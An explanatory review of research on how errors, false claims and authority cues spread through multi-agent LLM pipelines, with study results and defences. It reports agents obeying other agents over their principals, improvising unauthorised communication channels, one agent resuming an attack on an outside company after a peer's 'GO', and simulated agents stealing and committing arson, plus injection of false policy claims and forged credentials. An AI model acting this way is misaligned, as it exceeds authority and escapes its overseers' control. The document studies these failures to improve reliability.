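The threshold determines whether an error can persist by circulating. In a chain, an error needs to pass each handoff only once, so its chance of reaching the end is the product of the transmission probabilities at each stage. If a wrong figure has a 90 per cent chance of passing from researcher to analyst, 70 per cent from analyst to writer and 95 per cent from writer to reviewer, it has about a 60 per cent chance of reaching the reviewer (0.90 × 0.70 × 0.95).

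Xie and colleagues define their chain as five agents in a strict one-way line, but they don't mention this exception. They estimated β and δ by planting a codeword in one agent and recording which agents repeated it over five rounds, with 20 trials for each network. The spectral radii in the table follow from their descriptions of the networks.

| Network of five agents | Spectral radius | β | δ | Agents with the codeword at the end |
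|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star (a hub linked both ways to four others) | 2 | 0.67 | 0.000 | 100% |
| One-way chain | 0 | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% |
| Chain with some links back | 0 to 1.7 | 0.85 | 0.020 | 82% |
| Every agent linked to every other | 4 | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% |

The chain has a spectral radius of zero, yet the codeword reached 92 per cent of its agents. The round-by-round equation can still describe a chain, because it uses each agent's actual neighbours. But the fitting procedure starts every agent at the same level, the average share of agents that had the codeword after the first round, and so loses the agents' order in the chain. The paper later calculates how far βρ(*A*) exceeds δ, but only for a star and a fully linked network.

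The codeword was a random string, so the agents had no reason to doubt it. The experiment measures copying, and a recovery rate near zero is unsurprising. The same equation fitted less well when Xie and colleagues applied it to logs of real attacks, and β ranged from 0.22 to 0.985 depending on the software framework. Of two frameworks with the same star shape, one ended up with the false claim in 42 per cent of cases and the other in nearly 100 per cent, so the outcome can't be predicted from the network's shape alone.

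In another of their experiments, they placed a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source in the first agent's standing instructions. By the end, every agent had adopted it in five of the six frameworks, and 89 per cent had in the sixth, even though the teams included reviewing agents. An error's spread also depends on where it starts. In the LangGraph framework, an error planted in the central agent reached the whole group, while one planted in a worker had an infection rate of 9.7 per cent.

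Wording changed the results just as much. A false claim inserted as a plain statement almost never reached the final output, except in one setting, where it did so 47 per cent of the time. When presented as company policy, it reached the final output in 85 to 100 per cent of runs in every framework but one. So β depends on how a claim is phrased as well as on which agent reads it.

### Tracking where a claim came from

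Xie and colleagues also built a defence that sits between the agents and leaves their links unchanged. It splits each message into single claims and compares them with a graph of claims it has already confirmed. It passes on claims that follow from the confirmed ones and returns those that contradict them to the sender, with the conflicting evidence and a request to rewrite. The defence has three modes for new claims that the graph neither supports nor contradicts. The lightest labels them as unverified and lets them pass, the middle one checks those from influential agents, and the strictest checks them all against a store of reference knowledge.

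| Defence | Runs with no infected result | Runs with a usable, uninfected result | Tokens per usable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents reread their own work | 32% | 32% | 12,749 |
| Cheapest mode | 89% | 88% | 21,227 |
| Middle mode | 93% | 91% | 30,844 |
| Strictest mode | 94% | 93% | 57,610 |

The paper's figure of at least 89 per cent of runs protected is the average for the cheapest mode. Protection was much weaker in some settings, falling to 58 per cent in LangGraph against claims presented as policy. Against false security warnings, even the strictest mode protected only 77 per cent.

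Two rival defences kept the error out of the final result in 76 and 79 per cent of runs, but mostly by disrupting the work. Only 16 and 11 per cent of runs ended in a usable, uninfected result. Detecting errors did little without blocking them. When Xie and colleagues left detection on but switched off blocking, the system protected 3.1 per cent of runs, compared with 2.2 per cent with no defence.

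The defence also shows that, in a job of a few rounds, the speed of spread can matter more than whether the system is above the threshold. In LangGraph, the cheapest mode cut β from 0.42 to 0.07 and the final share of infected agents from 80 to 18 per cent. But the fitted recovery rate, δ, was zero, so βρ(*A*) was still larger than δ. The model therefore predicts that the claim would keep spreading slowly if the agents worked for longer.

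### Visible faults and hidden ones

Other experiments seem to conflict on whether errors grow or fade, partly because they use different kinds of error. In *OrchestraBench*, Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026) planted five kinds of fault in a sequence of arithmetic steps. When a tool failed, Claude Sonnet 4.6 detected the failure, calculated the value without the tool and always got the right final answer. When an instruction was ambiguous, it correctly guessed the intended operation in 30 per cent of runs. It never recovered from corrupted context, conflicting results from earlier steps, or acting too early.

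The pattern largely held when the same sums appeared as a loan application passing through four roles, although recovery from tool failures dropped to 70 per cent. Two other Claude models also recovered from every tool failure but almost never recovered from the three hidden faults. Retrying didn't help with hidden faults because the fault was still there on the second attempt.

In a further 750 runs, Chen and colleagues varied the length of the sequence from three to seven steps. A hidden or ambiguous fault corrupted an average of 0.93 later steps in the shortest sequences and 4.67 in the longest. Longer sequences have more steps to corrupt, and the share of later steps corrupted stayed between 91 and 93 per cent at every length. For the hidden faults, this was almost inevitable because each step takes its input from the one before, and the researchers acknowledge that part of the result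 follows from the design. The experiment used a single agent working through stages, so it doesn't test handoffs between separate agents.

### What the later agents can see

An agent can recover from hidden faults if it has something to compare them with. When Chen and colleagues gave the model a trusted copy of the previous step's value and allowed it to correct anomalies, it recovered from 67 per cent of the ambiguous and hidden faults, compared with 8 per cent when it had the same permission but no trusted copy.

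In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) studied a pipeline with the same four roles as the bank's. Only the researcher saw the company's filings, and each later agent received only the previous agent's text. After the researcher finished, a program altered 346 figures across 140 questions, changing most by 15 to 40 per cent. In the paper's example, the program changes Boeing's cost of goods sold from $63.1 billion to $71.2 billion. The analyst uses the altered figure to calculate a rise of 8.3 per cent, the writer attributes the rise to supply problems, and the reviewer approves the report, which is internally consistent.

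The altered figures became harder to find as the text changed. The table shows how many of them two detectors found after each stage. One was GPT-4o, which looked for suspicious figures without having any sources to check, and the other was a program that compared numbers with known correct values.

| After the | GPT-4o without sources | Program with correct values |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% |
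| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% |

These rates probably overstate how often errors go undetected, because a figure that the writer left out also counts as undetected. In a second experiment, with Gemini 2.5 Flash agents, only 60.7 per cent of the altered figures remained at the end, even without checks. So despite the paper's title, the number of planted errors fell along the way. However, the count includes only the altered figures themselves, so it would presumably exclude a wrong percentage that the analyst had calculated from one of them.

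In the same experiment, a check at the end left 58.4 per cent of the altered figures in the report, while checks at all three handoffs left 16.2 per cent. Singh and Pawar conclude that when a check happens matters more than whether there is one. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the check at the end could only report errors and had no agent to correct them. An end check that returned the report for rewriting might have done much better. Their advice to check early still makes sense, since a raw figure is easier to compare with a filing than a sentence about cost pressures is.

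Correlated failure is also a problem for their formula for longer chains. The three checks missed 24.6, 48.3 and 89.3 per cent of the altered figures respectively. All three missed 23.1 per cent, compared with the 10.6 per cent expected if the misses were independent, because the later checks missed most of the figures that the first had missed. The first check caught 75.4 per cent on its own, and the other two added 1.5 percentage points.

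In about a third of the cases the checks caught, the next agent removed the wrong figure without adding the right one. The reports scored 3.93 out of 5 for internal consistency, compared with 4.44 for reports checked only at the end. Even so, 69 per cent of the reports contained no planted errors, up from 19 per cent without checks.

In all three studies, the methods that worked had access to something known to be true, whether a previous value, the correct figures or a store of confirmed claims. Agents that only reread the text did much worse. A reviewer that sees only the report can check whether it is consistent but cannot tell a correct figure from a plausible wrong one.

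### Errors that fade

Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, found that errors shrank along the pipeline. Their main experiment is the only one here about mistakes that models made by themselves, rather than errors planted by researchers. In 500 runs, two or three models in turn answered questions on topics such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire, producing 1,250 answers. A hallucination score, which combines an AI judge's opinion with a comparison to reference facts, fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the third.

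Each of these agents saw the original question and all the earlier answers. The questions were also about general knowledge, so a later agent could correct a mistake using what it had learned in training. An analyst given a wrong figure for Boeing's costs usually can't do that. This difference alone could explain why errors faded in one study and persisted in the other.

However, much of the fall may come from differences between the models rather than from passing work along. GPT-5.3's average score matches the average for the first position to six decimal places, and Llama 3's matches the average for the third, so evidently GPT-5.3 always went first and Llama 3 always went third. A smaller test with the models in different orders helps to separate the effects of model and position. When GPT-5.3 went last, the final score was 0.326 or 0.338, compared with about 0.418 when it went first.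 A later position does seem to lower the score, but by less than the headline result suggests.

Factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769 over three agents, even though the hallucination score also fell. Jamshidi and colleagues followed individual claims from one agent to the next and found that agents corrected 35 per cent, made 7 per cent worse and deleted 11 per cent. Deleting a claim lowers the hallucination score without making the answer more accurate. The team planned to run chains of five and seven agents to see whether errors would rebound, but reports results only for chains of two and three.

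### One agent misled, or all of them

The effect of an error also depends on how many agents receive it directly. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, planted false information in six kinds of multi-agent system, including a sequence, a debate and a mesh in which agents exchange messages freely. Average accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, when the false information was in material that all the agents shared, and by about 2 to 4 points when only one agent received it.

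When only one agent was misled, the others still had correct material to work from, unlike the later steps in the arithmetic sequence. Shared false information resembles a correlated failure more than a cascade, because the agents don't need to pass the error to one another. It can severely reduce accuracy, which fell from 38 to 8 per cent in the mesh system running Qwen2.5-14B.

Yu and colleagues also offer a method called REPA, which works for chains, to predict how far an error will travel. They change each agent's input, measure how much its output changes, multiply these measurements along each route through the system, and add the results. In a simplified version with one number per agent, suppose 80 per cent of a change in the researcher's notes carries over into the analyst's text, and half of any change in that text carries over into the writer's report. That route's effect is 0.8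 × 0.5 = 0.4. If the writer also reads the researcher's notes directly and that route adds 0.3, the total is 0.7. The full method uses matrices instead of single numbers because one kind of error can turn into another. It treats each round of a loop as a new step, so every route ends and the sum needs no spectral threshold.

REPA ranked experimental conditions by how strongly they passed errors on. Its rankings had an average correlation of 0.84 with the measured ones, compared with 0.47 for a direct regression from the planted error to the final output. REPA was not much better at predicting the size of the effect, with average errors of 0.22 to 0.24 compared with 0.25 to 0.26. It is therefore more useful for deciding which part of a pipeline to check first than for estimating how often the pipeline will fail. The trace-level amplification figures from Kim and colleagues measure extra work,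 so they are not comparable with these predictions or with the transmission probabilities above.

### What planted errors leave unknown

Apart from the results on general-knowledge questions, all the evidence on spread in these studies comes from errors that researchers planted. Planting an error lets researchers trace it from a known starting point, but it doesn't show how often errors arise on their own. If 60.7 per cent of wrong figures survive to the final report, a researcher agent that gets 2 per cent of its figures wrong leaves about 1.2 per cent wrong at the end, and one that gets 20 per cent wrong leaves about 12 per cent.

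Natural errors may also differ in kind from those tested. Singh and Pawar did not test changes of less than 5 per cent, which they think may be common in practice. An agent might also copy a real figure from the wrong year. A check that looks for each number somewhere in the filings would find that figure and accept it.

It isn't clear whether natural errors spread more easily than planted ones, and none of these studies reports comparing the two in the same pipeline. A planted figure doesn't come from the model, so another copy of the model may be less likely to accept it. When a mistake comes from the model's own habits, the next copy may well share them and accept the mistake. But a model may also mark a figure as uncertain, which could lead the next agent to check it, whereas a program that swaps one number for another leaves no such warning.

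## Why does an agent behave differently when its input comes by another route?

An agent can behave differently when a message's content stays the same but its form, channel or named sender changes. This interface-triggered behaviour limits what ordinary testing can show, because a developer trying out an agent usually types requests as a user would, while in a pipeline most of the agent's input comes from tools and other agents.

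A model reads only the text that the harness puts in its context window, so the route a message took can matter only if it changes that text. A control experiment in *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) fits this account. An agent read a claim, such as that a manager had approved an expense, and chose whether to take a protected action, such as paying it. The claim reached the agent through different arrangements of relays, but its final wording was always the same. In 12,480 calls to four models, none of the 27 comparisons between routes showed a large effect, defined in advance as a difference of at least 10 percentage points with a 95 per cent confidence interval that excludes zero. Smaller effects remain possible.

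### One message in four settings

Suppose the bank's analyst sends the reviewer this message: "Debt is 2.1 times annual profit. Figures checked. Ready for the loan committee." The table lists four ways the reviewer's response could change while the message stays the same.

| Cause | What changes | What the reviewer might do |
|---|---|---|
| Format | The message comes as a record with a field "checked: yes" instead of as sentences | Take the field as proof of a completed check and leave the filing unopened |
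| Apparent sender | The label names a bank employee, a database, the orchestrator or the analyst | Approve at once for the orchestrator but question the analyst |
| Context lost or added | A note that the company changed its accounting year drops out on the way | Approve a ratio that rests on nine months' profit |
| Neighbours' example | A shared log shows three other reviewers approving similar reports within seconds | Approve just as quickly |

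Format and sender can change while every fact stays the same. A missing note or an extra log entry changes what the reviewer knows, so those two causes fit the definition only if "content" means the message itself. This distinction helps in deciding what to repair. The handoff needs fixing if the reviewer never saw the note about the accounting year, since it may be reasoning correctly from what it has. But if a field called "checked" is enough to stop the reviewer from examining the work, the fault is in the reviewer.

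### Valid format, poor evidence

Harnesses often require agents to write their output in a fixed format, so that the next program can read it, and reject anything that doesn't fit. *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation* (Rahman, 2026) tested whether passing such a check indicates anything about the quality of the evidence behind the output. The study used 60 cases based on a US database of consumer complaints, each in four versions: one intact, one that had lost detail through compression, one with parts missing, and one with conflicting material. The model GLM-5.2 handled every version in three stages, for a total of 720 calls: a decision, an audit of the decision, and an escalation stage meant to recover from problems.

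| Evidence | Decisions in valid format | Audits in valid format | Escalations in valid format | Valid outputs that counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 51% | 52% | 42% | All |
| Compressed | 85% | 80% | 72% | None |
| Parts missing | 58% | 68% | 53% | None |
| Conflicting | 79% | 88% | 63% | None |

Damaged evidence made the output more likely to pass the format check, although for evidence with missing parts the rise could be chance. But the success rate fell to zero. Rahman counted a stage as successful if its output had a valid format and the model also gave a positive answer in a field for judging validity. No human graded the decisions. The zeros may therefore mean that GLM-5.2 detected the bad evidence, as a bank would want. The audit stage did flag the damage in all 141 of its readable outputs on damaged cases.

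A harness that checks only the format would miss this. It would have ignored the field that contained the warning and let through 51 of the 60 decisions made from compressed evidence, compared with 30 of 59 made from intact evidence. Noticing the damage didn't repair it either, as none of the 112 readable escalation outputs on damaged cases counted as a recovery. Rahman cautions that a pipeline that could retrieve evidence or call in a person might do better. The study covers one model and one run.

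Testing how format influences an agent requires changing the format and observing the agent, whereas Rahman changed the evidence and observed the format. The closest example is a control in which Zhu and colleagues attached metadata to a claim. The metadata was laid out like a sender's credentials but gave no one any authority, and they expected it to have no effect. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super acted on 50 per cent of false claims with no label and 83 per cent of those with the meaningless metadata. The metadata added some words, so this isn't a pure test of layout, but none of those words gave the model a reason to act.

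The whole harness (the software around a model) can make a much bigger difference. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks computer systems outside its task. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that this rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the harness and system prompt (the standing instructions) of OpenAI's commercial product. However, OpenAI's technical report from the same day says that such prompts encourage the model to stay within bounds, whereas the research prompts were short and generic. The comparison therefore changes the instructions as well as the harness, but it is still a good reason not to assume that an agent's test results in one harness will hold in another.

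### The same request from a user and from an agent

A model should respond to an instruction according to who sent it. The bank's reviewer should follow an instruction from the bank but ignore the same sentence on a web page, and developers train models to make that distinction. Problems arise when an agent gives a sender more authority than the sender has.

*The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025) tested models from 2025 and found that every one carried out a harmful request from a peer agent, including models that had resisted the identical request from a human user. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) found that an agent was more likely to comply with another agent's unsafe requests when the requester had the higher status. In Yang's experiments on opinions, however, the sender's label made almost no difference to the response.

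Zhu and colleagues tested every claim in two versions, one in which it was true and one in which it was false, and the agent read the same text in both. Because it couldn't tell the versions apart, a label that raises the rate of action in both makes the agent more willing to act but no better informed.

When the researchers added a sender's authenticated identity together with delegated authority, Claude Sonnet 5 took the protected action on false claims 33 to 42 percentage points more often, and Nemotron 33 to 38 points more often. Both models also acted on true claims more often, by similar amounts.

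On a different set of 60 tasks, the label gave only an identity and no authority to approve anything. Claude acted on none of the false claims, with or without the label. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick acted on 98 per cent either way, while Nemotron's rate fell from 50 per cent to zero when the label was added. Llama's rate was about 52 points lower when a credential was expired or irrelevant than when it was current. Because the same label can make one model more cautious and have no effect on another, a developer has to test it on the model that will read it.

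A pipeline can also take the final decision away from the model. In another of Zhu and colleagues' experiments, Nemotron and Llama requested the protected action in more than half of the cases where the proof of authorisation was invalid. A simple program checked each proof before the tool ran and blocked all of these requests. But the program can't catch a false claim that has a valid signature. *PCM* (2026) points out that authentication proves who sent a message, but the recipient has reason to doubt the sender's claims. It proposes that each message include supporting records from a log that the sending agent cannot write to.

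### Does work as a subagent teach deference?

Anderson reports that OpenAI partly blames subagent training for its agents' deference to one another, but OpenAI's own explanation is narrower. The company trains its frontier models to divide work among subagents and exchange information with them through an official collaboration tool. In rare cases during training, agents that didn't have the tool improvised their own channel, and training then reinforced the habit. OpenAI believes the habit began because agents generalised from training with the tool, where working with other agents was rewarded.

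This explains why the agents communicated, but not why they obeyed. On obedience, OpenAI's blog post reports only that agents "did not consistently distrust goals passed along by other agents". In the Hugging Face incident, one agent had stopped because it doubted that it was allowed to attack an outside company. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and continued.

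Redwood Research, an AI safety group, argues that a model may come to treat any agent it meets as a teammate if it mostly meets other models while training in a team. Subagents in a team earn their reward together, and to earn it they have to accept new assignments from the orchestrator and build on tactics that other subagents have found. A subagent that ignores instructions is usually less useful to the team, so training should remove that tendency.

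The argument from incentives is plausible, but nobody has yet isolated the effect. A direct test would be to train two copies of a model identically except for the subagent work, then give both the same request from a user, an orchestrator and an unknown agent. Anderson suggests an easier check, which is to find out whether Anthropic trains its models in a similar way, since its agents also coordinated without permission. OpenAI is building training environments that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions.

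### What the relays change

When Zhu and colleagues let the relays rewrite the message, the route had a large effect in 10 of 27 comparisons, compared with none when the wording was fixed. In one authorisation setting, they compared how often agents carried out the protected action when false claims arrived by each of two routes. GPT-5.4's rate was 33 percentage points lower by the second route, and Claude's was 17 points lower. Nemotron's rate didn't change, and Llama's rose by 7 points. No effect appeared in as many as three of the four models.

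Lost signatures can explain little of this, because a valid proof still arrived in at least 97.5 per cent of cases on the second route. The wording around the proof presumably explains the rest. An analyst's "the figures look consistent" can easily become "figures checked" after two summaries. The experiment doesn't show whether longer routes are safer or more dangerous, because the routes differed in several ways besides length.

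When an agent behaves oddly in a pipeline, it makes sense to compare the text it received with the text the first agent sent. If they differ, giving the agent the original wording will show whether the handoff caused the odd behavior.

### Emergence World and the neighbours' example

Other agents can influence an agent even when they send it no instructions. *The Troy Moment* (2026) studies this with programming tasks that have no honest solution. The program has a real bug, and a protected test passes only if the program gives a result that no correct repair can produce. The experimenters kept the task the same and varied what an agent learned about its peers and whether it saw a forged authorisation. They also put agents in teams of three with shared files and a message board. Agents typically checked a peer's claim before acting on it, which suggests that they don't simply copy a peer's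 bad example.

The best-known claim that the input's route changes an agent's behavior comes from a much longer experiment, *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026). It ran five simulated towns of ten agents each for 15 days. Four towns each used a single model, and the fifth mixed all four. The agents had more than 120 tools, voted on laws and died if they ran out of energy. The rules forbade theft, violence and arson, but the tools made all three possible. The table gives rule-breaking as a share of all actions.

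| Model | Alive at the end of its own town | Rule-breaking in its own town | Rule-breaking in the mixed town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 0% | 0.04% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 of 10 | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 10 | 0.4% | 0.5% |

Emergence AI, the company behind the study, drew attention to the first row. *EMERGENCE WORLD* reports that Claude agents that had been peaceful among themselves took up intimidation and theft in the mixed town, which suggests that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its peers. The company has a commercial interest in this conclusion. Verdict reports that the company builds agents and orchestration systems for businesses, and that its chief executive, Satya Nitta, used the results to argue that safeguards inside models will never be enough and that such systems need a separate layer of formally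 verified safety. However, the company has released its prompts and logs, and it says that its findings are not causal claims about the models.

#### Three acts by one agent

According to the paper's appendix, the Claude result is based on only three rule violations, all by Kade, one of the mixed town's two Claude agents. Flora, a Gemini agent, had burned down Kade's home twice and the library twice. On day 10, Kade threatened Flora once and stole from it twice. The agent with the same name and role in the Claude town committed no violations in 1,826 actions, compared with Kade's three in 4,122.

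Chance alone could produce that difference. At the mixed town's rate, 1,826 actions would produce 1.3 violations on average (3 × 1,826 / 4,122). If violations occurred independently, the chance of seeing none would be about 27 per cent (*e*^−1.3). But all three violations belonged to one quarrel, and counting it as a single event raises that chance to about 64 per cent. The other nine agents in the Claude town also had no violations, which makes luck a less likely explanation, though agents that live together aren't ten separate trials.

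Even if the difference is real, Kade may not have learned anything from its neighbours. Nobody in the Claude town burned down houses, so no Claude agent there had Kade's reason to retaliate. Kade also stole only from the agent that had attacked it. An agent that had picked up a general habit of stealing would presumably have robbed bystanders too.

Grok's behavior changed much more, and in the opposite direction. Its agents broke rules about a tenth as often in the mixed town as in the all-Grok town. Akkil and colleagues credit the restraining influence of a "low-violation majority", but elsewhere they describe the Claude pair as living among a "high-violation majority". In fact, two Gemini agents committed 216 of the mixed town's 237 violations. The comparison has other weaknesses: Grok filled only three of the ten roles in the mixed town, and the all-Grok town survived for just four days.

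The paper also treats the mixed town's crime curve, which rose steeply and then plateaued, as evidence that the population influenced its members. The company's own report offers a simpler reason for the plateau: seven of the ten agents had died. Akkil told the magazine Shaastra that an agent that receives a hug tends to hug others within the next hour, and that crimes spread the same way. Imitation could explain that pattern, but agents at the same party or in the same fight also have the same reasons to act.

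#### The missing control

Emergence AI ran each town several times, but doesn't say how many, and published figures from one representative run of each. It says each town's overall behaviour was consistent between runs. That supports broad contrasts, such as the one between an orderly Claude town and a violent Grok one, but a single agent's outburst could still vary from run to run.

To rule out run-to-run variation, the company would need to run the Claude town and the mixed town many times from the same starting point, with the live news and internet access switched off, and publish every run. It could then compare how often the agents in the two Claude roles break a rule in each town, counting the runs in which it happens. If each town is run once and there is no real difference between them, and rule-breaking occurs in only one run, that run is equally likely to be of either town. If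 those agents broke a rule in all five mixed runs and in none of five Claude runs, chance alone would produce that split only once in 252 times.

Repeated runs would still not distinguish imitation from retaliation. To do that, the experimenters could add a script to the Claude town that burns buildings on the same schedule as Flora. If Kade steals from the arsonist there too, provocation is enough to explain the thefts.

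## Why can a better component make the whole system worse?

Suppose the bank puts two more agents in front of its analyst. An extractor copies figures out of company filings, and a checker reviews them. The old extractor gets 90 per cent of the figures right and leaves a blank when it fails. Blanks are easy to spot, so the checker finds and fills in 90 per cent of them. As a result, 99 per cent of the figures that reach the analyst are correct (90 + 9).

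The bank then installs a better extractor, which gets 95 per cent of the figures right. Its errors are plausible wrong numbers, and the checker corrects only 20 per cent of them, so 96 per cent of the figures end up correct (95 + 1). The analyst now receives four times as many wrong figures as before, even though the new extractor makes half as many errors as the old one.

If *e* is the extractor's error rate and *c* is the share of its errors that the checker corrects, the system's error rate is *e*(1 − *c*). This was 0.10 × 0.10, or 1 per cent, with the old extractor and is 0.05 × 0.80, or 4 per cent, with the new one. With this checker, the new extractor would have to get 98.75 per cent of the figures right to match the old system. If it left blanks as the old one did, the system would reach 99.5 per cent accuracy. The harm comes from how the extractor fails, which an accuracy score doesn't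 show because it counts a blank and a wrong number as the same error.

These figures are invented, but real agents also recover from visible failures far more often than from hidden ones, as Chen and colleagues found.

### Improvements that defeat themselves

The bank could repair its system by training the checker on the new extractor's mistakes. But retraining the other models in a system doesn't always help. Wu, Guo and colleagues showed this in *Fixes That Fail* (2021), before language-model agents were common. They studied systems of separately trained models in which upstream models feed their output to downstream ones. They call a change a self-defeating improvement if the upstream model does better on its own test but a downstream model does worse, even after retraining on the new output.

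To explain how this happens, they split the downstream model's avoidable error into three parts:

avoidable error = upstream error + approximation error + estimation error

Suppose the best conceivable system would get 2 per cent of cases wrong. The best possible reader of this upstream model's output gets 5 per cent wrong, the best reader of the type the engineers chose gets 7 per cent wrong, and the one they trained gets 10 per cent wrong. The 8 points of avoidable error are therefore 3 points of upstream error (5 − 2), 2 of approximation error (7 − 5) and 3 of estimation error (10 − 7). Improving a component makes the whole system worse when it raises at least one of these errors by more than it lowers the others.

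Upstream error can rise when the upstream test doesn't measure what the downstream model needs. An image model may get better at telling cats from dogs by treating all dogs alike, which makes its output useless to a second model that identifies breeds.

Approximation error rises when the downstream model is a type that can't use the better output. In one of Wu and colleagues' illustrations, the upstream model places points on a plane, and the downstream model separates two classes with a straight line. The improved upstream model puts the points closer to their true positions, but the true boundary is curved, so a straight line now separates the classes less well.

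Estimation error rises when the downstream model could use the better output but has too few examples to learn how. Wu and colleagues illustrate this with a model that can draw curved boundaries but has only six training examples. The better output makes the best boundary more complicated, so six examples are no longer enough to find it.

An upgrade can also do harm when a downstream model combines the outputs of two upstream models. If their errors cancel out, correcting one model can make the combined output worse. The upgrade might instead make one model's output identical to the other's, so that the second adds no information. Voting agents can lose accuracy in the same way. If the bank replaces three independent voters, each right 95 per cent of the time, with three copies of a model that are each right 97 per cent of the time but always err together, the majority's accuracy falls from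 99.3 to 97 per cent.

#### Cars, pedestrians and a better depth estimate

Wu and colleagues tested the idea on a system like one a self-driving car might use. The upstream model compares the two images from a stereo camera and estimates each point's disparity, which is how far it shifts sideways between the images. A fixed formula turns disparity into distance, and two downstream models then look for cars and pedestrians. The researchers trained one version of the upstream model to minimise distance errors and another to minimise disparity errors. The second version had a lower average disparity error, 1.21 compared with 1.28.

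The table shows average precision, a detection score out of 100, for two types of detector retrained on each version's output.

| What the system detects | Detector | With the old upstream model | With the improved one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | Point-RCNN | 39.91 | 38.75 |
| Cars | Frustum PointNet | 33.64 | 32.78 |
| Pedestrians within 20 metres | Point-RCNN | 34.42 | 27.64 |
| Pedestrians within 20 metres | Frustum PointNet | 43.02 | 43.10 |

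Wu and colleagues attribute the losses on cars to mismatch. Distance is a constant divided by disparity, so a given small error in disparity causes an error in distance that grows with the square of the distance. The error is sixteen times as large at 40 metres as at 10. The improved model was more accurate within 20 metres and less accurate beyond that, and most cars are far away. The drop in car detection was small, but it appeared with both detectors.

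That explanation doesn't work for pedestrians, because the test counted only those within 20 metres, where the upstream model had improved. But the detectors had also trained on distant pedestrians, whose outlines were now noisier. When Wu and colleagues left the distant ones out of training, the improved upstream model gave better results than the old one with both detectors. For Point-RCNN, though, this change only brought the score back to 34.20, about its original level.

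Developers seldom retrain the surrounding agents when they replace a language model, so a pipeline can also suffer simpler losses like the one in the extractor example. Wu and colleagues' definition excludes these losses.

### Habits that only partners understand

Components can also depend on one another through conventions. *ConventionPlay* (2026) describes a convention as a feature of two agents' joint behaviour that, once known, is enough for them to coordinate. Driving on the left is an example. Agents co-adapt when they settle into such conventions and each comes to work best with its current partners.

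*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) gives the classic demonstration, using agents that learn by trial and error. Two players each choose one of ten levers without communicating, and they score only if they choose the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents that practise together soon agree on a 1-point lever, but each pair settles on its own, so agents from different pairs usually fail to match. Strangers who pick at random among the nine 1-point levers match only one time in nine, averaging 0.11 points. They would do much better by choosing the 0.9 lever, which both can identify because it is the only one with a different value.

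Other-play is a training method that finds the 0.9 lever. It randomly relabels everything in the game that could trade places without changing the rules. With π₁ and π₂ as the two agents' strategies, φ as a relabelling and *J* as the score, it looks for the strategies with the highest average of

*J*(π₁, φ(π₂))

Relabelling shuffles the nine equal levers, so agents can't use an agreement to pick "the third lever", but they can still recognise the 0.9 lever. In the card game Hanabi, where players see everyone's cards except their own and must rely on hints, agents trained with this method, called other-play, scored higher with separately trained partners than ordinary agents did. In *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) call the private signals of ordinary agents "handshakes" and note that other-play needs a list of the game's symmetries, which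 is hard to compute.

#### Is a lit lamp a cat or a dog?

Language models have habits from training, and two developers' models can have opposite ones. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a game in which Alice sees either a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. They gain 10 points for a correct guess and lose 10 for a wrong one. Alice can switch a lamp on or off without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal, which guarantees a total of 5. If Bob guesses whenever he sees the lamp, using it earns an average of 20*p* − 10 points, where *p* is the chance that he reads it as Alice means it. She should therefore use the lamp only if *p* is above 75 per cent.

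In one game, Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, acknowledged that there was no inherent reason to prefer either meaning, then chose a lit lamp to mean a cat because it considered that the usual choice. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, decided that the "natural convention" was for a lit lamp to mean a dog. Gemini always used the same code, so it could coordinate with a copy of itself. A pipeline of two Gemini agents that relied on this signal would work until someone replaced one of them with GPT-5.2.

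A stronger model isn't necessarily a safer partner. The small Qwen3-14B usually chose the cautious strategy. Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which has about a trillion parameters, always switched the lamp on, whichever animal it saw. GPT-5.6 Sol, however, removed the wall far less often than the older GPT-5.2. When Hayler and colleagues told GPT-5.2 that its partner was an identical copy, it removed the wall in about 5 per cent of games instead of 75, but it still had no consistent code to rely on.

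Agents consistently removed the wall once they were all given the same short written principle, which was to avoid any signal that an equivalent one could replace. The principle reduced failures in five of nine games for GPT-5.2 and in six for Grok 4.1 Fast, but it also made agents too cautious in games where they could have worked out a convention as they played.

Some partnerships don't depend on private conventions. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026), language models played Hanabi both in mixed teams and with copies of themselves. The mixed teams reliably scored between the weaker model's copies and the stronger model's copies, so swapping a better player into such a team should help. Separately trained driving agents in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) did as well with one another as with copies of themselves.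 Private conventions matter most when several signals would work equally well and nothing in the task favours one of them. Even then, shared culture can lead agents to the same choice, as when the models in another of Hayler and colleagues' games independently matched A with 1 and C with 2.

### Replacing one agent in a trained team

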